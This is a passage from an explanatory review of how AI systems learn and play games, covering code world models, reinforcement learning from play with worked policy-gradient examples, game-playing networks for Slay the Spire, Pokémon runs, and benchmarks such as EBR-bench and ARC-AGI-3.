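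Gemini 2.5 Pro was also the opponent. In that role it chose its moves directly, after reasoning in writing, and it had the same rules and the same five recordings. Each pair played 200 games, 100 with each side moving first:

| Game | Program won | Draw | Gemini won | Program's wins by forfeit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tic-tac-toe | 5 | 195 | 0 | 0 |
| Connect Four | 200 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Generalised tic-tac-toe (invented) | 182 | 1 | 17 | 0 |
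| Generalised chess (invented) | 200 | 0 | 0 | 189 |
| Backgammon | 200 | 0 | 0 | 200 |
| Quadranto (invented, hidden information) | 166 | 8 | 26 | 16 |
| Hand of War (invented, hidden information) | 68 | 14 | 118 | 16 |

A player forfeited by attempting an illegal move or failing to give a usable one, and the harness didn't list the legal moves, so the perfect score in backgammon isn't evidence of better strategy. Connect Four and generalised tic-tac-toe are much better tests because nearly all of those games ended through play rather than forfeit. In both, the same model, given the same text, won almost every game when it wrote a search program and lost almost every game when it chose the moves itself.

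The researchers also asked Gemini to write functions that estimate who is winning, and used a tournament to pick the best. Strategy guides contain this kind of knowledge. The functions improved play in only two of the ten games, generalised tic-tac-toe and a bargaining game. In the others, the search did about as well when it instead played random moves to the end of the game and counted the results.

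If illegal moves are the main problem, a much smaller program is enough. Lou and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Flash write code that only checks whether a move is legal, and improve it using error messages from the game. When the model proposed an illegal move, the code rejected it and the model chose again. The finished code let no illegal moves through in test runs of 145 different games, though the chess version took 64 rounds of correction. Across 16 two-player games, Gemini 2.5 Flash with this check won 56.3% of its matches against the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had no check, and lost 38.2%.

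### Where the programs failed

The code world model for Hand of War correctly predicted the effect of a move about 98% of the time in new games. It still lost about 60% of its games to a player that moved at random. It lost 118 games to Gemini, 50 of them by forfeit. Its function for guessing the hidden cards was right about 94% of the time, and small errors of this kind may have been enough to mislead the search.

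Results were worse for gin rummy, a card game with a complicated scoring phase. After 500 calls to the model, the program still failed about a quarter of the tests on new games. It beat Gemini only because Gemini forfeited almost every game. Against a search that used the game's real code, the program forfeited 94% of its games.

Backgammon is a more surprising case. Lehrach and colleagues describe their programs as about equal to a search with the real code in all the games without hidden information. But in their detailed results, the backgammon program lost more than 90% of its games, although it passed 99.9% of the tests on new positions.

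Aguilar Martín (2026), in *When a Verified World Model Still Loses*, explains how a program can pass its tests and then play badly. The recorded games come from random players, and a search for good moves soon reaches situations that random players almost never reach. Aguilar Martín added a tiebreak rule to a small board game, which decided only 2.5% of random games but about half of those between competent players. A search without the rule agreed with the real game in at least 98% of the positions it visited, but it scored 40.4% over 4,800 games, when a player as strong as its opponent would have scored about 49.5%.

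The expected harm from a missing rule is

$$\text{danger} = c\,(1-r)^N$$

where $c$ is the loss in score if the program lacks the rule, $r$ is the share of random games in which the rule comes up, and $N$ is the number of recorded games in the test. With $r = 0.025$, five games miss the rule $0.975^5$ of the time, or 88%. A hundred games miss it 8% of the time.

More recordings make a test more likely to catch the error, but the models didn't learn the rule from them. Aguilar Martín left the tiebreak out of the written description but gave example games in which it applied, including some chosen for that reason, to two versions of GPT-5.4. Neither version worked out the rule, but both programmed it correctly when the description included it. The test covered only one kind of rule and one family of models, so results may be better with other rules or models.

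Rule books suit this use because they are meant to cover every rule, even those that rarely matter. They contain little about which moves are good, but a search can work out much of that from a correct program.

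## Training models by letting them play (2025 onwards)

A program that correctly implements a game's rules can be used to train a model as well as to support a search. The model plays thousands of games, the program records who won, and the model learns from the results. AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero became strong through this kind of practice, and in 2025 several groups tried it on language models.

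Practice gives a model information that a fixed body of text can't. A model that has read many beginners' games may well fall into the trap from the first section by playing 3...Nf6, which allows checkmate. If it then trains by playing, it loses when it makes this mistake and gets a lower score than it does after 3...g6. If it avoids checkmate, it reaches positions created by its own moves, including bad ones, and its results show how well it plays them.

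### One round of practice, step by step

Suppose that a model playing Black in this position chooses 3...Nf6 with probability 0.6, 3...g6 with 0.3 and 3...Qe7 with 0.1. Its opponent always plays the checkmate when it can, and Black wins half the games after the other two moves. A win scores $R = 1$ and a loss $R = -1$. One round of training, by a method called policy gradient, goes like this:

1. The model plays a batch of games, picking moves according to its own probabilities.
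2. The game program scores each finished game.
3. The training software subtracts a baseline $b$, the average result so far, to get the advantage $A = R - b$.
4. It adjusts the model's numbers $\theta$ by

$$\Delta\theta = \eta \sum_{\text{games}} A \sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid s_t)$$

Here $y_t$ is the model's reply in state $s_t$, $\pi_\theta$ is its policy, and $\eta$ is the step size. AlphaGo's self-play update had the same form but used the game's result alone in place of $A$.

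In this example Black's average result is $0.6 \times (-1) + 0.4 \times 0 = -0.6$, so a loss has an advantage of −0.4 and a win has one of +1.6. Let the batch contain two games, a loss with 3...Nf6 and a win with 3...g6. For a very simple model with one adjustable score per move, the update adds $\eta A(1 - \pi)$ to the score of the move it played and subtracts $\eta A \pi$ from each of the others, where $\pi$ is that move's probability. With $\eta = 0.5$, which is far larger than real training would use, the numbers are:

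| | Nf6 | g6 | Qe7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability before | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| Change in score from the loss | −0.08 | +0.06 | +0.02 |
| Change in score from the win | −0.48 | +0.56 | −0.08 |
| Probability after | 34% | 56% | 9% |

If Black had lost the second game too, perhaps through a blunder thirty moves later, the update would have made 3...g6 less likely, although there was nothing wrong with the move. The two moves can be distinguished only by their averages over many games, which are +0.6 for 3...g6 and −0.4 for 3...Nf6.

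When the player is a language model, $y_t$ is the whole reply, including any reasoning before the move, so the update changes the probability of every token in that reasoning. Reasoning that tends to come before a win becomes more common, without anyone having to judge whether it was sound.

### Chess puzzles with a chess network as judge

In *Can Large Language Models Develop Strategic Reasoning?*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025) applied reinforcement learning to chess with three small open models: Qwen2.5 with 3 billion and 7 billion parameters, and Llama 3.1 with 8 billion. The models chose single moves in positions from Lichess puzzles rather than playing whole games. Each prompt gave the position in FEN and a list of the legal moves, and the model reasoned in writing and named one move. The training set had about 19,200 positions.

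The researchers compared two rewards. The sparse reward was 1 for the puzzle's solution and 0 for anything else. The dense reward was the winning chance that Ruoss and colleagues' 270-million-parameter network assigned to the move. Both versions also rewarded the model for using the right format and writing in English.

Their training method, GRPO, takes its baseline from a group of answers to the same prompt. In the trap position, suppose that four answers are g6, Qe7, Nf6 and Nf6, and that g6 is the official solution. With the winning chances used earlier, the rewards compare like this:

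| Answer | Dense reward | Minus group average | Sparse reward | Minus group average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| g6 | 0.53 | +0.27 | 1 | +0.75 |
| Qe7 | 0.51 | +0.25 | 0 | −0.25 |
| Nf6 | 0.00 | −0.26 | 0 | −0.25 |
| Nf6 | 0.00 | −0.26 | 0 | −0.25 |

The sparse reward penalises the sound move Qe7 as heavily as the move that allows checkmate. The model also learns nothing about chess when no answer in the group is the solution, because all the rewards are then equal. A model that finds the solution in 5% of attempts has about a 66% chance of missing it in all eight attempts.

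The dense reward usually worked better than the sparse one, which failed completely for the smaller Qwen model and for Llama. Training with the dense reward also worked better than fine-tuning the models to copy the best moves without reasoning. But no model solved more than 25 to 30% of the test puzzles.

Hwang and colleagues compare this with 66.5% for a model rated 1800, a figure they take from Ruoss and colleagues. That model is gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct. So the models trained with a strong chess network evaluating their moves did much worse than a text predictor that, as far as anyone knows, had learned chess only from written games.

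Poor reasoning was one possible cause of the plateau. To test this, the researchers fine-tuned two of the models on 1,000 examples of chess reasoning from OpenAI's o3, then repeated the reinforcement learning. The models wrote much fuller analyses but plateaued at about the same level, with Llama doing slightly worse than before.

The researchers then ran two tests of how well the original models understood chess. In the first, the model received a position and one to five legal moves and had to write the resulting position. All six models, three base versions and three chat versions, scored 0.0%. In the second, the model had to pick the better of two moves. The chat versions scored between 52.0% and 53.7%, barely above the 50% that guessing would give. Two base versions scored well below 50%, probably because many of their answers were unusable.

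Hwang and colleagues conclude that the models had learned too little chess in pretraining and that reinforcement learning mostly strengthens abilities a model already has. They infer this from the models' failures, without measuring how much chess was in the training data. They also didn't vary the amount of chess, so their experiment can't show that more would have removed the plateau. The test of resulting positions was strict, since one wrong character in the FEN counted as a failure. The experiment also used only 19,200 positions, far fewer than the 530 million that Ruoss and colleagues used.

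Other results do fit the diagnosis. The paper cites ChessLLM, a language model that reached a rating of 1788 without an outside search after it was fine-tuned on 20 billion tokens of complete games. Queen, the 2026 system that joins a language model to a chess network, lost every game when its builders skipped the early training on where the pieces stand and how they move. *Xiangqi-R1* (2025) describes a similar order of training for Chinese chess, in which a model with 7 billion parameters was trained on positions with expert comments and engine evaluations before it went through reinforcement learning.

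Too little exploration could also hold such models back, because a model learns nothing about a good move it never tries. *VAM* (2026), another chess case study, is about controlling which moves a model explores during this training.

The plateau isn't a limit on language models in general, since the best models of late 2026 play far better. But their success doesn't show what caused the plateau, because nobody outside the companies that made them knows how much chess they read or practised.

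### Self-play in three small games

*SPIRAL* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) trained language models by having them play complete games against themselves, without an expert judge. The games were tic-tac-toe, a simple trading negotiation and Kuhn poker, in which each player gets one of three cards (a jack, a queen and a king) and may bet a chip on having the higher card. A prompt specified which side the model was playing, and the only reward came at the end of the game.

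Self-play has the advantage that the opponent improves along with the learner. But it creates a difficulty with the baseline, because the two sides may not have equal chances. Suppose that the first player in tic-tac-toe averages +0.4 and the second −0.4. A win as first player is then only 0.6 better than usual, while a win as second player is 1.4 better. Liu and colleagues kept a separate running average for each side of each game:

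$$b_{G,p} \leftarrow \alpha\, b_{G,p} + (1-\alpha) R_p, \qquad A_{G,p} = R_p - b_{G,p}$$

Here $G$ is the game, $p$ is the side, and $\alpha$ sets how slowly the average changes. Without the separate averages, the reasoning that the models wrote before each move shrank from about 2,000 characters to almost none, and their scores on general reasoning tests fell from 44% to 40%. With the separate averages, the reasoning stayed at 1,300 to 1,500 characters.

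Training lasted 400 rounds with 128 samples of play in each, about 51,000 in all. The researchers then gave the models eight tests of mathematics, science and general knowledge, none of which had been part of the training. For comparison, they fine-tuned other copies of each model on 25,000 games by a larger model, Qwen3 32B. These are the average scores:

| Model | Before | After copying games | After self-play |
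|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 34.0 | 39.7 | 44.5 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 39.5 | 46.1 | 49.6 |
| Octothinker-8B-Base | 25.8 | 27.0 | 33.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 23.9 | 25.0 | 25.9 |
| DeepSeek-Distill-Qwen-7B | 60.4 | 58.3 | 61.8 |

So the skill transferred, but mostly in the first three models, which had little or no training as assistants. The last two, which had already been through post-training, gained only 2.0 and 1.4 points. A base model often rambles or fails to finish an answer, and any practice that rewards careful reasoning followed by a clear reply might fix that. Training on Kuhn poker alone, a three-card game, raised Qwen3-4B-Base to 43.4, nearly the whole gain.

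The choice of opponent did matter, however. Training against random players failed, and training against a fixed model, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, improved the reasoning scores less than self-play did. Liu and colleagues think the learner found tricks that worked on that one opponent.

The researchers also looked for habits that might carry over from games to mathematics. In one example from Kuhn poker, the model holds the jack, faces a bet, and folds after working out that calling is certain to lose two chips while folding loses one. Using GPT-4.1, the researchers found this case-by-case analysis in 72% of late games and 71% of the models' mathematics solutions. But working through cases is common in written mathematics, so the similar percentages are weak evidence that the habit came from the games.

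The results in the games themselves look more modest once a random player is included. These are win rates against Gemini 2.0 Flash:

| Player | Tic-tac-toe | Kuhn poker | Negotiation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 17.5% | 21.5% | 15.6% |
| Random moves | 24.5% | 31.3% | 8.2% |
| Instruction-tuned model, no self-play | 52.7% | 48.5% | 46.2% |
| Model after self-play on all three games | 54.3% | 53.9% | 33.2% |

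The base model started below the random player in two of the three games, which suggests that it had trouble following the rules or the format. Self-play took it to about the level of the instruction-tuned model, higher in two games and lower in the third. Its win rate also rose in games it hadn't practised, from 7.8% to 31.6% in a version of Snake and from 0.2% to 99.8% in the dice game Pig. No one should win a dice game 99.8% of the time against a competent player, so its opponent, Gemini, must have played Pig very badly.

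Schmied and colleagues had also found that practice helps at this scale, when a small Gemma model learned to draw against a perfect tic-tac-toe player. No language model in these experiments reached expert level in a complex game.

### Slay the Spire without reading about it

Programs trained without any text reached a much higher standard in Slay the Spire, a complex card game for one player, and in its sequel. The player climbs a tower through a series of fights, adding cards to a deck along the way, and losing one fight ends the run. Fans have written a great deal about which cards to take.

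*Amber Eye*, by the developer 8e9f, describes a program that won 90 of 100 runs at the highest difficulty with one character, the Ironclad. The 95% interval for its win rate is about 83% to 94%. The program used the same kind of training as AlphaZero. Its network started with almost no knowledge of how the game works and played about 13.8 million games in a month on a desktop computer.

That is more than five games a second, which requires a very fast simulator. For the 100 test runs, the program controlled a copy of the real game and searched about 262,000 positions before each move, which took 30 to 60 minutes per run. The program couldn't see the random numbers that decide future card draws. Besides the simulator and the search, 8e9f lists reward shaping (giving extra rewards for progress toward a win) as part of the training.

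*AlphaDefect* (Chen, Yu and Komiyama, 2026) gives a much fuller account of a program for the sequel, Slay the Spire 2. Each of six characters has its own network, which makes every decision. At the highest standard difficulty, the networks won 62 to 77% of runs when they played their most probable choice, and 68 to 80% when they also ran a short search in the hardest fights. Human players of all skill levels won 11 to 20% of the runs they uploaded to a community site, depending on the character. The networks also played 866 runs of the released game on a public livestream and won 645, almost exactly as many as the researchers' tests predicted.

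A run with the Defect, one of the characters, takes about 800 decisions, and a good player can still lose through bad luck. The researchers took 241 runs that the Defect's network had lost to one of the last two bosses and replayed both fights from the same starting point with different random events. The same network won 98 of the 241. A loss is therefore poor evidence that any particular decision was wrong, and the training needed several kinds of help to learn from such results.

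The simulator ran a few hundred copies of the game's own code at once, without graphics, and produced 5,000 to 10,000 decisions a second.

The network received rewards throughout each run. Each floor was worth 0.02 points, the bosses of the first two acts usually 0.1 and 0.5, the first of the two final bosses 1.5, and a win another 4. An early attempt that died on the tenth floor scored higher than one that died on the fifth, so the network could learn from its losses long before its first win.

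Chen and colleagues also changed how training credits choices made outside fights. Taking a card may help only in a boss fight 100 decisions later. Standard training multiplies the direct credit by a factor such as 0.95 for every decision in between, which would leave $0.95^{100}$, or about 0.6%. The researchers instead reduced the credit for card choices only once for each later choice outside a fight, so the length of a fight didn't affect it. They didn't test how much this change helped by itself.

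Half of the copies practised single fights, starting from situations that the network had reached in its own runs. DAgger similarly trained a learner on the states it reached, but an expert corrected the learner there, whereas here the network made a fresh attempt. The practice fights may matter less than they seem to, since removing them late in the Ironclad's training made no measurable difference.

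None of the final networks trained on human games, although an early reward for the Defect, which the researchers later removed, compared its deck size with those of winning human players. The game also gave the networks information that a person would have to read or work out, including each card's cost, type and effects, and the damage it would do after all modifiers. When the researchers hid these computed results and continued the Ironclad's training, it won 49.0% of test runs, compared with 57.3% for an unchanged copy. When they hid the identities of cards, relics and enemies, it won none of 1,000 test runs.

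### What practice costs

A win or a loss gives at most one bit of information, which for the Defect is spread over about 800 decisions, while a recorded game provides an example to copy at every move. This difference is a large part of why practice takes so many games. At an hour per game, a person would need nearly 1,600 years to play all of Amber Eye's training games.

AlphaDefect's six networks each trained on 1.3 to 6.7 billion decisions, for a total of 14.2 billion. *Lessons from reaching level 6 in Craftax* (Cornelisse, 2026) reports that a network starting from scratch needed 20 billion steps to learn Craftax, a game of survival, crafting and dungeon fights. The network reached 71% of the maximum score.

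These networks are far smaller than language models and don't write anything before they act. If a language model wrote 1,400 characters of reasoning for each decision, as the models did in *SPIRAL*, 1.3 billion decisions would take about 1.8 trillion characters. A language model may need fewer decisions because it starts with more knowledge, but nobody could afford to train one this way for every game.

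A program that starts with no knowledge of a game may win too rarely to learn from practice. In Generals.io, an online strategy game, a player wins by capturing the enemy's general. According to *Reinforcement learning · Generals.io*, a program that moves at random on a full-size board almost never does this, so it almost never gets the result it needs to learn from. The developers therefore trained the program to copy human games before it practised. They downloaded 347,000 replays and kept 16,320 games between strong players for this training. AlphaGo also started by copying human games.

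Hwang and colleagues' models trained with the sparse reward seldom found the right move, much like the random player in Generals.io. Pretraining on enough good game text would have made them more likely to find it, and practice could then have made them play it more often. AlphaDefect's rewards for each floor served the same purpose without any text, but someone had to know the game well enough to choose them.

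The specialists' skill is also narrow. AlphaDefect needed a new network for each character, and the Defect's network can't play the other five characters or chess. That network still did well in a later version of the game, winning 76.9% of its runs after the researchers added the new cards to its vocabulary. A general language model can make some progress in hundreds of games, and *How well can AI play Slay the Spire?* (Chen, 2026) reports that the best ones win up to 20% of runs at Slay the Spire's hardest setting.

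Practice is the better way to become an expert at a single game with a fast simulator, but it isn't an option for a game that someone will play only a few times or that nobody can simulate.

### Whether leading models practise games

The makers of leading models have disclosed only patchy information about whether those models practised chess. OpenAI's statement about the chess games in GPT-4's pretraining data doesn't cover practice, and Elon Musk's remark about how little effort xAI had spent on chess is too vague to rule out some practice for Grok 4. It isn't publicly known whether the Gemini models at the top of the chess rating list practised the game.

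A sudden improvement, such as the one from Gemini 2.5 Pro to Gemini 3 Pro, isn't enough to answer the question either. Liu and colleagues found that practising poker raised models' scores in mathematics. Training on mathematics problems might likewise improve a model's chess without any chess practice.

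## Unfamiliar games and learning during play (2025 onwards)

When a model plays a well-documented game well, you can't tell from its moves whether it worked them out or remembered them. Pleiss and colleagues avoided this problem in chess by scattering the pieces, but that method doesn't suit most games. Researchers can instead test a model on a game released after its training, or one that hardly anyone has written about. The model can't recall a published solution to such a game, though it may still use general knowledge, such as the idea that a small deck often beats a large one in card games.

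Poor play in a famous game is easier to interpret, because the model probably didn't lack advice. In 2025 the best-known example was Pokémon.

### Slow progress through Pokémon

In Pokémon Red and Blue, two versions of a 1996 game for Nintendo's Game Boy, the player walks through towns and caves, trains creatures to fight, and must win eight badges before the final battles. Fans have written walkthroughs for practically every step. In February 2025 Anthropic announced that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had won three of the badges in Pokémon Red, and began streaming the model's play publicly. An older model, Claude 3 Sonnet, had not left the house where the game begins. Claude 3.7 Sonnet needed tens of thousands of actions to win its third badge.

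Claude played from screenshots, with a place to keep notes and a tool for pressing buttons. It often misread the Game Boy's small, low-resolution images, and a whole game was far too long to fit in its context. Much of what went wrong therefore came from misreading the screen or forgetting earlier parts of the game, which reading a walkthrough can't fix.

The developer Joel Zhang gave Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro a more helpful harness. The harness read facts from the game's memory and passed them to the model as text, along with a map of the places the model had explored. With this help, Gemini finished Pokémon Blue in May 2025. According to Google's technical report on Gemini 2.5, that run took 813 hours, during which Zhang was still changing the harness, and a second run with a fixed harness took about 406 hours. The model spent much of that time generating replies, so the hours can't be compared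 with a person's.

The same report describes a case in which text about another version of the game hurt Gemini's play. In Pokémon Blue, a thirsty guard blocks the road until the player brings a drink from a vending machine. In a later remake, the guard wants an item called Tea, which doesn't exist in the original. Gemini repeatedly became convinced that it needed the Tea and spent many hours looking for it. Once its context had grown well beyond 100,000 tokens, Gemini also tended to repeat its earlier actions instead of making new plans, much as the small Gemma model did in the bandit games.

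In August 2025 OpenAI's GPT-5 finished Pokémon Red in 6,470 steps, about a third of the 18,184 o3 needed. Gemini 3 Pro finished a sequel, Pokémon Crystal, later that year. These runs used harnesses that supplied game data as text, and each project built its own. The comparison between GPT-5 and o3 is fairly reliable, but a comparison between a GPT model and Claude would partly reflect differences between their harnesses.

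### A card game and its sequel

Epoch AI's benchmark SpireClimb, from October 2026, uses Slay the Spire, the card game that Amber Eye learned through practice alone. Models have to play by clicking on the screen, for long stretches and without help. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra won 98% of its runs at the base difficulty. At the hardest difficulty, GPT-6.1 Sol won 20% and Astra 17%, while the other models won almost none. Top human players win an estimated 85% of runs at that difficulty.

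Six months earlier, the best models had struggled to beat the game. The game is nearly ten years old, and people had written most of the advice about it long before then. New fan writing is therefore unlikely to explain how models went from rare wins to a win rate above 90% at the base difficulty. They must have improved in some other way, perhaps by planning better, handling the screen better or practising similar tasks.

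To check how much the models relied on what they had read, the researchers also tested them on Slay the Spire 2, which came out in March 2026. Astra won 35% of its runs at the sequel's hardest difficulty, twice its rate in the original. However, the sequel's hardest difficulty is easier than the original's, and top human players win about 95% of their runs on it.

The human figures allow a rough correction for difficulty. The odds of winning are

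$$\text{odds} = \frac{p}{1-p}$$

where $p$ is the win rate. For top players the odds rise from $0.85/0.15$, or 5.7, in the original to $0.95/0.05$, or 19, in the sequel, an increase of about 3.4 times. If the easier setting helped Astra by the same factor, its odds would rise from 0.20 to 0.69, which is a win rate of about 41%. It actually won 35%, as it might if it had lost a little by knowing less about the new game.

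But the calculation depends heavily on the estimates for humans. If top players won 90% of their runs in the sequel instead of 95%, the same method would predict a win rate of only about 25% for Astra, and its actual result would look surprisingly good. The comparison can't detect a modest benefit from reading, though it can rule out that Astra merely recites advice about the original.

The sequel is also partly familiar. In *Claude Plays Slay the Spire 2*, an account of a test from the month of the sequel's release, ndwang notes that the game keeps the original's basic pattern of play. A reader of old strategy guides would already know to think about which cards to leave out of a deck and when to take a risk for a reward. Astra also appeared several months after the sequel, so its training data may have included discussions of the new cards. Mantell and Stewart infer only that the top models'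 scores on the original did not come entirely from prior knowledge.

### Thirty attempts at an obscure board game

A person who loses at an unfamiliar board game usually does better the next time, and Epoch AI built EBR-bench to find out whether models do too. It uses Earthborne Rangers, a fairly obscure board game in which the player explores a wilderness and pursues objectives. The game consists almost entirely of cards, so weak vision shouldn't be the main obstacle. A person takes two to four hours to play through the part that Epoch tests.

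In July 2026 Epoch AI reported results for Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, which had each played the same game up to 30 times in a row. The models received the rulebook, a database of cards and a map. They were told that only the last fifth of their playthroughs would count, and were encouraged to take notes and learn from mistakes. Their scores stayed roughly flat and far below that of an experienced human player, who completed 20 of the 21 objectives.

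Epoch guessed that the models did better at first than many newcomers, who it thought would achieve between 0 and 8 objectives in a first playthrough, most likely towards the lower end. Having a rulebook and being able to read it quickly seems to have given the models an advantage at the start, but they barely improved over thirty playthroughs.

Most of the trouble came from a part of the rules called fatigue. In many games damage lowers a health score, but here it removes cards from the player's deck, and the day ends when the deck is empty. A player who takes less fatigue therefore gets more turns. Epoch's figures fit a simple formula in which the player uses one card per round and loses $f$ more to fatigue from a deck of 24:

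$$\text{rounds per day} \approx \frac{24}{1+f}$$

A playthrough lasts five days, so the differences add up:

| Player | Fatigue per round | Rounds per day | Rounds in five days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert human | 0.6 | 15 | 75 |
| GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 | 2.1 | 7.7 | about 39 |
| Random play | 3.5 | 5.3 | about 27 |

The expert deals with dangerous creatures and obstacles first, then goes after the objectives. The models often rushed towards the objectives, took avoidable fatigue and left useful cards unplayed. They played about half as many rounds as the expert, so they had little chance of a similar score.

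They also explored too little. Before each playthrough, the player builds a deck from four backgrounds, four specialities and two roles, which gives $4 \times 4 \times 2 = 32$ basic types. Epoch estimates that the best deck may allow twice the score of the worst. A model could have tried most of the types once in its 24 practice playthroughs, but every model used one type in at least half of its playthroughs, and some used nothing else. Newer models did not explore more, as GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.1 tried four to five times as many decks as Claude Opus 4.8. Gemma had lost little by ignoring untried buttons in a game of 50 presses, but here, never trying a better deck limits a model's score in every later playthrough.

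### Two strategy guides

Epoch then gave the models a strategy guide with all the advice one experienced player could think of. With the guide, they achieved 2 to 3.5 more of the 21 objectives, depending on the model. Epoch considered this a modest gain, since the guide practically gave the models the answers.

The knowing-doing gap may explain part of this. A player can read in a guide that they should remove threats efficiently before pursuing an objective, but they still have to work out which creature is the threat this round and which card removes it using the fewest resources. The models had trouble with this kind of decision.

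In late July Epoch AI replaced the guide with one that recommended a specific deck and listed the steps for getting a high score. Epoch notes that this version improved scores more than the first did. The difference suggests that the models were better at following instructions than at applying general advice. However, choosing a deck and a plan is much of the game, and the second guide supplied both, so a model that scored well with it had not necessarily learned to play.

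Few published guides for other games resemble the second guide. It covered a fixed opening segment with known objectives, and a guide like it would be much harder to write for a game that changed more between playthroughs.

### How to tell learning from a good start

Epoch AI has changed its method several times since July, according to its *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)*. A model's main score used to be the average of its final playthroughs, but it is now the better of the last two. If a model achieves 6 and 10 objectives in those two playthroughs, it scores 8 under the old method and 10 under the new one. Scores from before and after the change therefore can't be compared directly.

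A high final score may only mean that a model was good from the beginning. To measure learning, Epoch also runs each model with just two playthroughs and tells it to score as high as possible immediately. The learning score is

$$L = S_{10} - S_{2}$$

where $S_{10}$ is the score after a run of ten playthroughs and $S_2$ is the score in the short run. A model that achieves 12 objectives in both cases has learned nothing useful from practice, while one that goes from 5 to 9 has a learning score of 4, although it plays worse than the first.

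Epoch also tested fifteen people between mid-July and mid-August 2026, two of whom dropped out early. They used the same game engine and had the same information as the models, with up to ten playthroughs and up to 60 paid hours. The best human score so far is a perfect 21. Epoch measured people's learning by comparing their first two playthroughs with their last two, because a person can play a game for the first time only once. This may exaggerate human learning if people treated their first playthroughs as exploration, though Epoch found no sign of that in the game records.

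A model's memory in these runs depends on its notes and on compaction, in which software replaces the older part of a conversation with a summary when the conversation grows too long. In August, Epoch found that the timing of compaction can affect scores as much as the first strategy guide did. When compaction happened earlier, GPT-5.5 scored 13.3 percentage points higher, or nearly three objectives, while Claude Fable 5 scored 11.9 points lower. Some of the flat results in July may therefore reflect an unsuitable memory setting as well as an inability to learn.

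Generality Labs reached a similar judgement in an outside audit in July. It praised the game as a test but argued that the setup held back learning. Agents often left contradictions in their notes and recorded irrelevant anecdotes instead of long-term strategies. The auditors proposed making the agents reorganise their notes regularly. Epoch declined, saying that keeping useful notes is part of the ability it wants to measure.

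### One card, and then real improvement

GPT-6 Astra raised the scores sharply in September 2026. According to a summary on Epoch AI's page for the researcher Benjamin Ou, Astra got a perfect score in more than half of its attempts by exploiting one overpowered card. The card let it bypass much of the fatigue and travel that made the game difficult. Epoch banned the card on 22 September and removed it from all the reference material.

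Epoch accepts that using the card was a legitimate strategy, and the best human player in its tests had relied on it too. Other models had played the card, but none had worked out how much it could do. Every model could look up the card and read the rules, so Astra's advantage was in what it inferred from the same text. But once a player has found the trick, a perfect score is weak evidence of how well it makes the many smaller decisions that Epoch wanted to test.

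The ban didn't noticeably change the scores of several other leading models, so their earlier results remain useful. Epoch now says that frontier models score better than the median human on average, and occasionally as well as the best humans.

Models kept repeating the same strategies, so Epoch also introduced an alternative harness in which a head agent can hand games to up to four subagents, since several players might explore more possibilities. The published leaderboard still uses a single agent.

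Learning scores also began to rise. At the time of the audit they were close to zero or negative, so some models did no better, or did worse, after more practice. By October, Claude Opus 5.5 achieved five more objectives with ten playthroughs than with two in one experimental setting, and other leading models achieved between two and three more. Epoch reports that more capable models have taken better notes over time. This is the most direct explanation for the higher scores, because models can carry lessons from one playthrough to the next only through notes and summaries.

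In *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans*, Ou identifies Gemini 4 Neon, Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2 as the first models to improve substantially over ten playthroughs. This latest result is only a few weeks old, since Google released Gemini 4 Neon on 18 November 2026. Whether these three models were the first depends on what counts as substantial, because Opus 5.5 had already gained five objectives in one setting. The comparison with humans also needs some care because Epoch has measured learning differently in people and in models.

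In July, the leading models showed no benefit from thirty playthroughs. By the end of November, some improved clearly across ten playthroughs, so the July result was not a permanent fact about language models.

Epoch also tried runs of 18 playthroughs but stopped them in September because the extra playthroughs had little effect and cost a lot. The newest models came out after that, so it isn't clear whether they would keep improving after the tenth playthrough.

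### Games without instructions

Unlike Earthborne Rangers, which comes with a rulebook, the games in ARC-AGI-3 have no instructions. ARC Prize, the organisation behind the benchmark, designed them as small turn-based games in which the player has to work out what the controls do, what the goal is and how to reach it, and people can solve all of them.

The benchmark is based on a distinction that François Chollet, who created the first ARC test, drew in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). Skill is how well a system performs a task, while intelligence is how efficiently it acquires new skills. Chollet argues that high skill alone is poor evidence of intelligence, because developers can produce almost any level of skill in a single task by building in enough knowledge or supplying enough training data. A much simplified version of Chollet's formula is

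$$\text{intelligence} \approx \text{average over tasks of } \frac{\text{difficulty of generalising}}{\text{prior knowledge} + \text{experience}}$$

By this measure, a program that wins at Slay the Spire after 13.8 million practice games is highly skilled but learned inefficiently. A language model that has read every guide to a game also gets less credit for playing it well. ARC Prize therefore tries to limit prior knowledge to basic ideas that nearly everyone has and to count how many actions a player needs.

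ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports Astra's scores on games that are not public. ARC Prize tested the model with two harnesses. In the standard one, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The other, the provider adapter, also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and compresses long conversations.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
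|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

With the standard harness, the score depended heavily on how much the model reasoned, but with the adapter it was close to perfect at every reasoning setting. Astra could evidently learn these games, but it often lost something important when its notes were the only record of its earlier thinking. The adapter runs also cost less (about $19,000 for the best one, compared with $26,000 for the best standard run), probably because the model didn't have to work out the same things again.

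ARC Prize still reports the standard score as well, because it thinks a truly general system should be able to decide for itself what to write down. The adapter result is more relevant for judging whether current products can learn a new game, since it uses memory features that OpenAI designed for the model.

ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public and used the median number of actions among those who completed each level as its human baseline. With the adapter at maximum effort, Astra needed fewer actions than this baseline on 96.0% of levels, and 51.7% fewer on average. ARC Prize found that once a model understands how a game works, it usually acts about as efficiently as a person. Before the launch, ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient even after models could finish the games.

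Fewer actions mean that Astra needed less experience of the games, but action counts don't measure how much a model computes between actions. Training on the public ARC-AGI-3 games, or on imitations of them, could also have prepared a model for this style of puzzle. The results therefore don't settle how Astra would compare with people on Chollet's full measure, which also counts prior knowledge.

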